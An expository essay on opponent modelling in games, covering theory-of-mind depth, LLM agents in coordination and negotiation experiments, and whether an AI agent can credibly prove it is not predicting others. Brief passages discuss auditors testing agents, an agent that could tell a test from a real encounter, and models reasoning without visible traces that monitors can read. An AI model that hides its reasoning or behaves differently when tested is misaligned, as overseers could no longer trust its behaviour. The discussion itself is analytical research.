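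## How many levels of reasoning about others pay off

A row player who acts in game 2 as if it were game 1 is thinking about what the column player will conclude from its move. The column player could suspect this, and the row player could take that suspicion into account. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to reason about what others think, and its order is the depth of that reasoning. A player of order zero ignores the other player's thinking, a player of order one models it, and a player of order two models how the other player models them. Higher orders are possible in principle, but each takes more work than the one before.

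### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose two players have both played mostly paper so far. An order-zero player expects more paper from the opponent and plays scissors. An order-one player expects the opponent to reason this way and play scissors, so it plays rock. An order-two player expects rock and plays paper. An order-three player expects paper and plays scissors, as the order-zero player does. The table gives the result for the row player.

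| | Other is order 0 (scissors) | Other is order 1 (rock) | Other is order 2 (paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order 0 (scissors)** | draws | loses | wins |
| **Order 1 (rock)** | wins | draws | loses |
| **Order 2 (paper)** | loses | wins | draws |
| **Order 3 (scissors)** | draws | loses | wins |

A player one order ahead of its opponent wins, but a player two orders ahead reasons one step too far and loses, as it would if it were one order behind. For example, an order-zero player beats an order-two player even though it does not model its opponent at all.

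Reasoning too many orders deep about an opponent does less harm in some games. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) also includes a version of rock-paper-scissors with five moves, in which each move beats one other, loses to one other and draws with the rest. In this version, a player who reasons two orders deeper than the opponent draws instead of losing.

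De Weerd and colleagues simulated players that can adjust how deeply they reason about an opponent as they play. Their order-two player makes separate predictions at orders zero, one and two of theory of mind, and keeps a confidence score for orders one and two. Each score falls when its order predicts wrongly and rises when it predicts correctly, unless a lower order made the same correct prediction. A learning speed between 0 and 1 sets how far each result moves the score. At a speed of 0.6, a confidence of 0.9 in order one rises to 0.96 after a correct prediction and drops to 0.36 after a wrong one. A player that has overestimated its opponent therefore soon starts to reason less deeply.

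These players met in 500 runs of 20 games for each combination of learning speeds. Order one came out ahead of order zero whenever its learning speed was above 0.1, and won nearly every game when both sides learned quickly. Order two did almost as well against order one. Order three beat order two only narrowly, and a fast-learning order-three player lost on average to some slow-learning opponents. Order four had no advantage over order three, and the faster learner usually won.

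The same limit appeared in the five-move game, which suggests that the gains didn't run out just because three moves allow only three different predictions. The advantage of deeper reasoning also shrank in a game where two different moves beat each move, because knowing what an opponent expects does not determine what it will do. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-Based Models for Higher-Order Theory of Mind*, found a similar pattern in trading. First-order reasoning helped agents make better offers, and second-order reasoning helped further by taking account of competing offers, but the returns diminished after that.

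Deeper reasoning helps in these games only while the opponent is predictable, since a player who chooses at random breaks even no matter how many levels the other player reasons. In programming competitions, however, random players finish only in the middle of the field, because stronger programs win points from the predictable ones. The 2000 champion looked for patterns in its opponents' moves and allowed for the possibility that they were doing the same.

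### Why shallow reasoners survive

In some games, a fixed habit can do as well as any amount of reasoning. In a small version of the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole-dollar price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives the lower price minus $2. The best reply to $5 is $4, the best reply to $4 is $3, and the best reply to $3 is $2, so this reasoning rules out every price except $2.

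Against someone who names $5, a player who takes one step of reasoning and names $4 earns $6. A player who takes two steps earns $5, and one who takes three earns $4. Two players who take every step get $2 each, while two who take none get $5 each.

*Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991) studies what happens to such types in a large population where types that earn more become more common. Some players always choose the same action. Others are smart to some degree, meaning they know how common the simpler types are and what those types do, and respond accordingly. In the traveller's dilemma, fixed players who name $3, $4 or $5 eventually die out. Those who always name $2 survive alongside the smart players, because by then the smart players also name $2 and both earn the same.

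Stahl proves that if smartness has any upper limit, smart players never completely eliminate fixed players in any symmetric two-player game. If each further level of smartness also carries a larger penalty, and the penalty grows without limit, the smartest types die out.

One objection is that real agents play many different games. Stahl replies that a fixed player could carry a separate action for each game. That is plausible for a handful of games, but ten games with three actions each give 59,049 combinations, and only one may be right throughout. Stahl suggests that a fixed player could still manage by sorting games into a few broad classes. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, however, Robalino and Robson (2014) consider a world that keeps producing new games. They conclude that players who learn what others want have a clear advantage there, even if learning slightly reduces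 their payoffs, because they can use that knowledge in games they have never seen. Fixed actions can therefore replace modelling mainly where the same situations recur.

Different depths of reasoning can also coexist. Mohlin (2009) found that under plausible assumptions, evolution leads to a mixture of relatively unsophisticated types when players face unfamiliar games. The rock, paper, scissors table suggests one way this could happen. In a population with equal numbers of orders zero, one and two, every order wins, loses and draws equally often. An order-three player would do no better, so it would fall behind if the extra thinking reduced its payoff at all. This balance would not hold if players could recognise one another's order, because each would then choose to be exactly one order ahead.

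### Matching a partner's depth

Partners who want the same thing can fail to cooperate because they both make the same adjustment. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents built from one language model, LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct. For an order-one agent, the program prompts the model to predict what an order-zero partner would do, then gives it that prediction when it chooses an action. For an order-two agent, the prediction is of an order-one partner's action. Mu and colleagues stopped at order two, citing studies, including Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), which suggest that people typically reason no deeper.

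In the simplest of the four tasks, two agents choose A or B in each of 15 rounds and each score 5 points whenever they choose differently. They start from a failure, such as both choosing A, and each sees only the other's last choice. An order-zero agent switches to B. An order-one agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. An order-two agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two agents of the same order therefore make the same choice and fail every round, and so do agents of orders zero and two. If the agents are one order apart, only one switches, and they coordinate from then on.

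In a second version of this game, the agents see how often their partner has made each choice. In two other tasks, the agents cross a small grid to reach separate targets without blocking each other. In the narrower grid, one agent has to step away from its target to let the other pass. The last task is based on the cooking game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver onion soup. Mu and colleagues ran each pairing 30 times. The table gives the range of averages across pairings.

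| Task | Same order, or two orders apart | One order apart |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, last choice visible (points out of 75) | 0 | 75 |
| A or B, past counts visible (points out of 75) | 0 to 22 | 75 |
| First grid (steps, limit 30) | 23.4 to 30 | 5.9 to 6.1 |
| Narrow grid (steps, limit 30) | 29.9 to 30 | 7.1 to 8.1 |
| Overcooked (steps, limit 100) | 83.5 to 100 | 43.8 to 51.0 |

Two agents that chose by coin toss would average 37.5 points in the first task, so the mismatched pairs scored lower than they would have with no reasoning.

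Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's order. In each round it predicts what a partner of order zero, one or two would do, then checks which predictions were right. One version uses the order with the fewest mistakes so far. The other picks an order at random, with probabilities that depend on past accuracy. All three orders start with equal weight, and each wrong prediction multiplies an order's weight by about 0.37. If only the order-zero prediction is right in the first round, this version picks order zero with a probability of 58 per cent in the second. If the same happens again, the probability rises to 79 per cent in the third.

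Both versions scored between 70 and 75 points in the A-or-B games with partners of every fixed order. When two adaptive agents were paired, the version that relies on the best record scored 0, while the randomising version averaged 68 points if the agents saw the last choice and 64 if they saw the counts. Identical agents with the same history reach the same estimate and make the same choice, so they need some randomness to choose differently. In Overcooked, the adaptive agents also worked well with two partners that were not language models, and mostly classified them as order zero.

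The effect weakened when Mu and colleagues offered three options instead of two and made the model's answers more random. In the version with the last choice visible, mismatched pairs then scored 40.5 to 66 points and matched pairs 46.5 to 74. They made both changes at once, so the results don't show which mattered more.

These results do not make limited modelling a strategic advantage. The partners share every point, so neither gains by exploiting what it knows about the other's depth of reasoning. An order-two agent did badly with an order-zero partner because its program prevented it from reasoning less deeply, and the remedy was to model the partner more thoroughly.

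### When prediction improves the choice

A language model can predict another player's choices and then fail to act on that prediction. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had the older model GPT-4 play ten rounds of a game in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. If they match, the player who prefers that option gets 10 points and the other gets 7; otherwise both get nothing. GPT-4's partner was a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched half the time.

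When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round onwards. When it only watched the same game, it did so from the third. They then had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, and it began to alternate too. The number of rounds in which its choice matched the program's rose from five in ten to eight. Against an alternating partner, a player who always chooses its preferred option averages 5 points a round, while one who alternates perfectly in step averages 8.5. The program would have alternated regardless of GPT-4's reputation, so GPT-4 had nothing to gain from being known as stubborn.

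The same instruction helped when GPT-4 played with 195 people: GPT-4 and its partners matched choices more often, and the people's scores rose. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, asking GPT-4 for a prediction slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not significantly change people's scores. Information about a partner does not always make a model more cooperative. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and then cooperate for the rest of the game, it defected in every round.

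Training can also teach a model to use what it infers about others. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, used conversations between two characters with different private goals. In one, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. The model being trained wrote two hypotheses about the characters' mental states, and two possible remarks for each hypothesis. A simulation continued the conversation for up to four turns after each remark, and another model scored how far both characters had achieved their goals. Hwang and colleagues then trained the model on the hypotheses and remarks that led to the best scores.

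These are the average goal scores, out of 10, in 450 test conversations where both characters used the same version of the model:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.25 | 7.26 | 6.11 |
| Asked to describe mental states first | 5.93 | 7.30 | 6.67 |
| Trained on remarks only | 6.60 | 7.43 | 6.88 |
| Trained on mental states and remarks | 6.84 | 7.67 | 7.48 |

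The last two rows give the fairest test of what the mental states contribute. The mental states added 0.24 points for both Qwen models and 0.60 for Llama, so most of the smallest model's improvement came from learning to make better remarks. The descriptions covered the speaker's own beliefs and feelings as well as the partner's.

The table averages both characters' scores, so it cannot show whether modelling the partner better helps one side against the other. Hwang and colleagues also paired trained models with untrained partners of four sizes in the harder conversations. Compared with a model only asked to describe mental states, the trained 7B model achieved more of its own goals with three of the partners and did equally well with the fourth. The trained 3B model did better with two and worse with two.

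In competition, the value of more sophisticated learning can depend on a player's role. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi designed a two-player game in which both sides earn the same at equilibrium. At that equilibrium, one player chooses the action with their highest possible payoff most often, while the other chooses theirs least often. The researchers compared three kinds of learner. The simplest repeats actions that have earned high payoffs, the next responds to how often the opponent has made each move, and the most sophisticated also considers how its own moves will change the opponent's behaviour.

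When two learning programs of the same kind met, the one in the favoured role earned more, and the other had to be much more sophisticated to overtake it. The favoured role was also an advantage when 64 people played in pairs, and only 15 per cent of those in the unfavoured role beat their opponent. Those who learned in a more sophisticated way fell less far behind, but only because their opponents earned less.

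In a further experiment, people played against programs of a known depth. They earned more against the simpler program than against the sophisticated one when they had the favoured role, but the program's depth made no difference to their earnings in the unfavoured role. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between people because the experimenters set the opponent's depth, whereas people may differ in many ways besides how deeply they think.

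The accuracy of a prediction can matter more than its depth. In a test separate from their war-game tournaments, Goodman and Lucas gave their planners models of an enemy that were wrong by a controlled amount. The real enemy attacked only when it outnumbered the defenders by ten to one. The planner that evolves sequences of moves benefited from a model in which the enemy attacked at odds of nine or ten to one. When the modelled enemy attacked at lower odds, this planner did worse than when it assumed the enemy would do nothing. The planner that searches a tree of moves did better with any of the models than with none. The first planner's results still fell steeply as the model became less accurate even when it planned a single action, so planning too far ahead on a false assumption was only part of its problem.

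### What defection in one-shot games can show

Some researchers have reported that language models with stronger reasoning abilities cooperate less, which might suggest that thinking harder about others makes a model more selfish. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six versions of language models in four games, each played once: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma with the payoffs above, a trust game and a three-player game about contributing to a public good. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, a small Qwen model and Gemini 3 Flash, both with and without its reasoning mode, all defected almost every time. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public-good game.

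These results are weak evidence about opponent modelling. In the public-good game, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a model can find the best action by comparing payoffs, without predicting what the other players will do. Tewolde and colleagues also told every model to maximise its own points, so a model that defected was following its instructions.

The other two games do require predicting what the other player will do. In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest and the second whether to share the returns. Investing earns the first player 10 if the second shares and 0 otherwise, while keeping the money earns 6 or 4. The first player should invest only if the second is more than 50% likely to share. In the traveller's dilemma, naming $2 is best against someone who also names $2, but naming $4 earns more against someone who names $5 more than half the time and $2 otherwise.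 A model may name $2 because it predicted its opponent correctly, reasoned too deeply or remembered the textbook answer, and its choice alone cannot show which.

Switching on a reasoning mode changes more than how a model thinks about others, because it also gives the model more room to do arithmetic, check the rules and recall similar problems. Gemini 3 Flash is the only model that Tewolde and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, and it defected both times, so there is no difference to attribute to how it thinks about others.

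Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games more directly compare the effects of what models know about each other. Players met a new partner each round and could see that partner's recent history. The models averaged 0.32 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The average was 0.23 when they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. This difference is smaller than either margin of error (0.14 and 0.10). If the drop is real, it may be because language models handle long histories badly, one explanation the paper considers, rather than because knowing more about others is a strategic disadvantage.

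### Isolating the effect of a prediction

A better experiment would keep the language model, its instructions and the payoffs the same and change only the prediction. The demand game over $10 would suit this, because the best demand depends on what the other player asks for. Before choosing, each agent would receive an accurate forecast of the opponent's demand, a wrong forecast, or an irrelevant passage of the same length, so that all agents did a similar amount of processing. The experimenters could also vary the order of reasoning behind the forecast, as Mu and colleagues did, and pair each agent with opponents whose order of reasoning is known.

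The agent should sometimes make its forecast only after choosing. GPT-4 could predict an alternating partner's moves well before it acted on those predictions, so testing only its forecasts would have overestimated how well it played.

The experiment would also have to tell half the opponents whether the agent has a forecast and not tell the other half. If an accurate forecast lowers the agent's earnings only when the opponent is told about it, the loss comes from the opponent's reaction and not from the agent's own mistakes. Poulsen and Roos made the same comparison with people in Copenhagen when they disclosed or hid the second player's choice to look. Some of the opponents should be programs with fixed demands, which cannot react to what they are told.

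## Whether an AI system can prove that it is not modelling others

An experimenter can tell an opponent whether an agent has a forecast, and the opponent has little reason to doubt it. Outside a laboratory, the agent or its owner has to make the claim, and both have a motive to lie. In Chicken, for example, Anna averages a payoff of 2 when Ben knows she can't forecast his move, and 2.5 when he wrongly believes she can't.

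A limit on what an agent will learn can help it as much as a binding promise, if others believe the limit is real. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) studies games in which one player sends a message and the other then picks one of two actions. The second player does as well by publicly restricting what it will learn as by committing in advance to a rule for responding.

### A game with a hidden look

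An AI agent and a human again play the demand game over $10, in which each writes down a whole number. Before writing, the agent can now look, which means finding out the human's number by any method, including simulation. Looking costs the agent c dollars, and the human never learns whether it looked. One human in 20 always writes 9. The rest write whatever number they expect to earn them the most.

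Suppose the agent says it is not looking, and these strategic humans believe it and write 5. By writing 5 without looking, the agent earns 0.95 × $5 = $4.75 on average. If it looks, it can also write 1 whenever it meets a stubborn human, which adds an average of 0.05 × $1 = $0.05. The agent will therefore keep its word only if looking costs at least 5 cents.

If looking costs less, it beats every blind demand above 1, whatever the strategic humans do. The agent will then either look or write 1. A human who writes 9 gets $9 in both cases, so all the humans write 9. With nothing left to find out, the agent writes 1 without looking and earns $1. Its claim is true, but the temptation to look, which was worth at most 5 cents, has cost it $3.75.

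Kovařík and colleagues prove the general rule for games where one player can secretly simulate the other. An equilibrium without simulation remains an equilibrium when simulation is allowed if and only if the player would give up at least as much payoff to simulate as the information is worth against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. Even then, the humans don't have to believe the agent, and if they all write 9 anyway, its best reply is still 1.

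The agent doesn't need a perfect proof. A human who writes 9 gets paid only if the agent looks, so writing 5 is better as long as the human thinks the chance of a look is below 5/9. The agent can't lower the human's estimate just by saying that it doesn't look, because an agent that looks would say the same thing. Neyman's result implies that the damage comes from the human's suspicion, and that a look that stays secret does none.

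An auditor could make an AI system's claim that it is not modelling others more believable. If a look costs c, and the auditor catches it with probability r and imposes a fine F, the expected cost of looking is c + rF. When a look costs 1 cent and the auditor catches one in 100, a fine of $4 raises the expected cost to 5 cents, which is just enough to deter looking.

Two results from economics suggest that a small cost, or a cost that others can't estimate, gives little protection. *Learning before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2022) considers a buyer who can privately learn what a product is worth to her before the seller names a price. When learning is free, there are several equilibria, and the buyer and seller rank them the same way. When learning is costly, the outcome approaches the worst of these equilibria as the cost shrinks towards zero. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective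 Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), a sender publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and report only some of the results. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many more the sender can run, and the sender could gain from selective reporting, the sender never gets the payoff that a fully binding commitment would bring.

### Withholding data and identity

The agent's owner can try to prevent it from modelling a particular human by withholding that person's name and history. Cryptography can help prove that the agent lacked this information when it made its choice. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) defines a commitment scheme in which a sender first sends a message that fixes a choice without revealing it, then opens the message in a way that guarantees the choice has not changed. The agent could commit to its number before anyone draws the human's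 name from a large pool. When the agent reveals the number, the human can be sure that the number did not depend on anything the agent learned after the draw.

The seal proves nothing about what the agent learned beforehand. A language model learns a great deal from its training data, including how people bargain, and nobody can simply remove that knowledge for one negotiation. In the hidden-look game, however, general knowledge does little harm, because people can steer the agent only through a prediction that depends on their own choice. The agent may predict that one human in 20 is stubborn, but no single human can change that forecast by writing a different number.

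This protection weakens when the opponent is another AI model, because thousands of copies of one model may be in use. Once the agent recognises the model, it can use what it knows about that model in general to predict this opponent. The developer of a popular model would then have a reason to train it to write 9.

Hiding the model's name may not prevent recognition if the two sides exchange messages. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites work in which classifiers identified the model behind a text with high accuracy. Some researchers have found that models recognise their own writing more often than chance, but a test of ten models found that they rarely did. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained as assistants react to their own output, and describes this recognition as implicit. A model could therefore treat a copy of itself differently even if it fails to pick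 out its own text in a test.

The information that matters may be whether the other player's choices are correlated with the model's own, rather than who the other player is. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Cuhel, Za and Panos, reports experiments covering more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. To keep a model from reasoning from this correlation, its owner would have to hide any sign that the other player thinks like it.

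A model without data on its opponent may also assume that the opponent reasons as it does. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) tests how models predict each other when they cannot communicate or otherwise causally affect each other. Separate work on this kind of reasoning used GPT-5 as its main example. In an online discussion of that work, one commenter warns that a model that simply expects others to reason similarly and cooperate may be exploited, and sees some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this. Withholding data can therefore leave an agent with an inaccurate model of its opponent instead of no model.

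### Making a look expensive

If the owner can't rule out that the agent will look, they can try to make looking harder, for example by limiting the agent's computing time. But the value of looking grows with the stakes, while the simulation takes the same amount of computing. In the hidden-look game, a look is worth 0.5 per cent of the pot, which is 5 cents for a pot of $10 but $50,000 for a pot of $10 million.

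An agent can also spread the cost of modelling over many encounters. If it pays $20 to study a widely used model and then meets copies of that model 1,000 times, each forecast costs 2 cents. When $10 is at stake, that is too little to make the agent believable if it claims not to be modelling others.

The other side must also be able to check the limit. A cap on the length of the agent's written reasoning would be easy to verify, but a transcript that contains no opponent modelling does not show that none occurred. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Asking the model is no more reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* tested twelve models from six laboratories, concluded that models' descriptions of themselves are generic, and found no sign that stronger models describe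 themselves better.

An inspector could instead search the model's internal activity for a prediction about the opponent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used mainly open models for this kind of work, because companies don't let outsiders see the internal states of closed models. The paper also found that what models do doesn't always follow from what they believe, so an inspector who finds a prediction would still have to show that it affected the choice. An inspector who finds nothing may have searched in the wrong place.

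### Handing the decision to a readable program

A short program is much easier to inspect than a language model. Suppose the agent lets a one-line script, "write 5", choose its number, and the human reads the script before writing their own. The human can see that the script uses no information about them, and writes 5 too.

But the agent could also have published the script "write 9", and the human would then have written 1. A readable script proves that the agent isn't looking, but it also makes the agent the leader. A human who foresees this may prefer not to read the script, just as people in Copenhagen learned not to look at the first player's demand.

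*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3 under the payoffs used earlier. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change.

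This program reads its opponent only to compare two texts, not to make a prediction, so it secures cooperation with almost no modelling. The same method can support any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the demand game, that includes a 9–1 split as well as an equal one, so being readable doesn't determine which split the players reach.

Comparing program texts also fails easily. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld points out that the comparison breaks if one program has an extra space or words the same rule differently, as in "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the opponent's program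 instead. These treat two programs alike if they act alike. The sturdier design therefore relies on simulation, which an agent must avoid if it wants to prove that it is not modelling others.

Reading an agent's program can show how the program will choose, but not how the agent selected it. An agent could simulate the human, foresee a 9, and then submit the script "write 1". The script itself does not model the human, but a human who suspects the simulation will write 9. The agent therefore has to fix its script before it can learn anything about the human, as with the sealed number.

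The script must also be what actually makes the decisions. Oesterheld thinks published code could be a fairly literal model of how organisations deploy AI, and gives the example of a charity that shows others the code that manages its donations. In an earlier interview with Filan, he noted that an AI can bind itself more easily than a person because its code can be changed, as in the commitment race. However, the developer could later change the code again.

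### Delegating to a learning agent

Many advertisers bid for advertising space through automated agents that learn from results. An advertiser might point to its agent as proof of limited modelling. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, note that no-regret learners have no "theory of mind" and never try to punish or reward anyone. But the advertiser tells the agent what each outcome is worth, and can lie about those values.

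In their example, these are the row player's true payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 4 |

Bottom is always better for the row player. The column player prefers Left against Bottom and Right against Top. If both owners report their payoffs truthfully, the row player's agent learns to play Bottom, the column player's agent learns to play Left, and the row player gets a payoff of 2.

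Now suppose the row player's owner tells the agent that Top against Left is worth 5 instead of 1. The agent ends up playing Top half the time, and the other agent responds by playing Left only a quarter of the time. The row player's true average is then

0.5 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3) + 0.5 × (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 4) = 3.

As the lies get larger, the average approaches 3.5. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the owner gains by misreporting whenever a player has an action that is always best but would earn more as the leader, provided the agent accepts a wide enough range of values.

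In this example, it is true that the agent does not model its opponent, but its owner does, by working out how both agents will learn. To make delegation convincing, the owner would have to publish the values they entered and prove that these are their real values, which is harder than publishing an algorithm.

Owners as a group may have reason to want such proof. Kolumbus and Nisan also consider two firms that each pay 1/2 to make a unit, in a market where the price is 1 minus total output. If both firms tell their agents their true costs, each earns 1/36. Each firm gains by understating its cost to its agent, because the agent then produces more and the rival's agent produces less. When both do this, each earns 1/50, or 28 per cent less.

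### Disclosing information conditionally

An agent may have to reveal one thing in order to prove another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first country doesn't know how strong the second's army is. Inspectors could find out, and the two countries could then agree on how to divide the territory, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in the second country's defences.

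Suppose the first country gains 0.1 if its surprise attack hits the weak point and loses 0.3 if it misses. The weak point could be in either of two locations, so without the inspection an attack would lose 0.1 on average, and the first country won't attack. The inspection would reveal the location, and the first country would then attack and gain 0.1. A strong second country may therefore refuse the inspectors, and war can follow even though an inspection could have proved its strength.

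DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution lets each side make its disclosure depend on the other's commitments. The second country admits the inspectors only if the first has bound itself to accept the agreed division and leave the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that when players can disclose conditionally in this way, they can reach any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could expect if the others punished it. An AI agent could similarly show its decision procedure only to agents that have bound themselves not to exploit it.

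However, the model assumes that disclosures are verifiable and cannot be false. It explains when an agent would want to prove that it isn't modelling others, but not how it could do so. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that these abilities are "inaccessible to current systems". *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

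If reliable proof became available, agents might have little choice but to use it. When honest players can prove their case at no cost, others assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, an effect economists call unravelling. An agent that declined to prove its ignorance would then face demands for $9. Silence is less damaging when proof is expensive, or when others know that some honest agents cannot provide it.

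*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that a player who can disclose hard evidence may, in some equilibria, end up worse off than if disclosure were impossible. The recipient of a disclosure also has to be careful, because a true statement can steer them. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player judges each move by its worst possible result. The other player truthfully commits to a later choice, which rules out the worst result of one move. The cautious player switches to that move, and the other player's payoff rises from 2 to 3.

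### The cost of being readable

An agent that opens itself to inspection also becomes easier to predict. In matching pennies, for example, a published script is safe only if it chooses heads or tails with equal probability and its owner keeps the random numbers secret. Kovařík and colleagues mention privacy and trade secrets as further reasons a party may not want others to simulate it.

Suppose an agent is buying a part for which it would pay up to $80, and the seller's cost is $50. The seller thinks that three in four buyers would pay up to $60 and the rest up to $80. A price of $60 earns the seller $10 every time, while a price of $80 earns $30 a quarter of the time, or $7.50 on average, so the seller asks for $60 and the agent gains $20. But if the agent publishes its code to prove that it has no model of the seller, and the code contains the $80 limit, the seller asks for $80 and the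 agent gains nothing.

Cryptography may lessen this drawback. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes protocols in which someone commits to a set of rules, keeps them hidden and then runs them. The other participants find out if that person departs from the rules. The buyer's agent might use a similar protocol to show that it was following a rule it fixed in advance, without revealing the $80. Like the sealed number, this would not show what the agent knew when it chose the rule.

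Keeping the code secret protects a language model less than it would protect a short script, because others can learn a lot from the model's behaviour. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise standard strategies for repeated games, then applied the classifiers to language models' decisions. Behaviour varied systematically with the model and the language used, and the wording of the game sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

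Cuhel and colleagues needed only 5 to 10 scenarios to forecast how a model would behave in situations not used for calibration. On average, their forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in behaviour (R² of 0.51, with a maximum of 0.70). This shows that an opponent can learn a good deal about a model without seeing any code, though it doesn't show how often the opponent would guess a particular demand correctly. Models from different families also reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, so an opponent gains by finding out which model it faces.

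Being easy to test can also help an agent that isn't looking. In the hidden-look game, the human needs to know only that the agent gives in to a 9 less than five times in nine. An auditor could have several players secretly write 9 and check whether the agent ever gives in by writing 1. An agent that looked five times in nine would have less than a 2 per cent chance of passing five tests. The test measures only whether the agent's number depends on the other player's, so the auditor would not have to read any code or decide whether the agent had made a prediction. Like simulation, the test fails if the agent can tell it from a real encounter.

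## Using opponent models with a limit on losses

If an agent cannot convince others that it has stopped predicting them, it may as well keep predicting them, and it usually gains by doing so against opponents with fixed habits. It then needs protection from predictions that are wrong or that an opponent has deliberately encouraged. The simulated runner kept falling over until it could no longer see the blocker. Losing that information protected it, but an agent can instead keep its predictions and limit how much it risks on them.

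Suppose an agent plays rock, paper, scissors for a stake of 1. It predicts that its opponent will play rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. The best response is paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. But if the opponent played rock only as bait and now switches to scissors, the agent loses 1 a round. The equilibrium strategy, which plays each move a third of the time, averages 0 whatever the opponent does.

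The agent can combine the two by playing paper a fifth of the time and the equilibrium mix otherwise. It then gains 0.05 a round when the prediction is right and loses at most 0.2 a round when it is wrong. The 0.2 is the strategy's exploitability, which is the most it can lose, relative to equilibrium play, against an opponent that knows it. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1.

### Trusting a model only part of the time

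The agent could earn more than it does with this simple mixture at the same risk. An opponent that knows the mixture can win 0.2 a round with scissors but nothing with paper. Suppose the agent instead plays paper 8 times in 15, rock 5 times and scissors twice. An opponent can now win 0.2 a round with either scissors or paper, so the exploitability is the same, but the agent's gain against the predicted opponent doubles to 0.1.

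The restricted Nash response is a general method for finding such strategies. Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling introduced it in 2007 in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, describe how it works:

1. The agent starts with a fixed model of its opponent and a probability p that the opponent will follow it.
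2. It imagines a larger game that begins with a random draw. With probability p, the opponent has to follow the model, and otherwise it plays freely. Only the opponent sees the result of the draw.
3. The agent finds an equilibrium of this larger game and plays its own part of it.

The free opponent knows that the agent hopes to profit from the model, so it plays whatever punishes that attempt most. In rock, paper, scissors, the agent's answer depends on p:

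| Probability p that the model holds | Agent's strategy | Gain if the model is right | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

When p is exactly 2/3, several strategies are equally good, including the one that plays paper 8 times in 15. According to *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), a restricted Nash response is also the best response to the model among all strategies whose exploitability stays below some limit. An agent can therefore choose a strategy based on either its confidence in the model or the loss it is willing to risk. Johanson and colleagues tried the method in two-player Texas Hold'em, where it produced strategies that were much more robust than best responses and still exploited opponents' suspected habits.

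How much confidence the agent needs depends on the game. *Opponent-model search in games with incomplete information* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2023) gives an example that works like a card game. The opponent draws a card numbered 1 to 5 and says "a" or "b". After "a", the agent bets on either 1–3 or 4–5. After "b", it bets on either 1–2 or 3–5. A correct bet pays 1.

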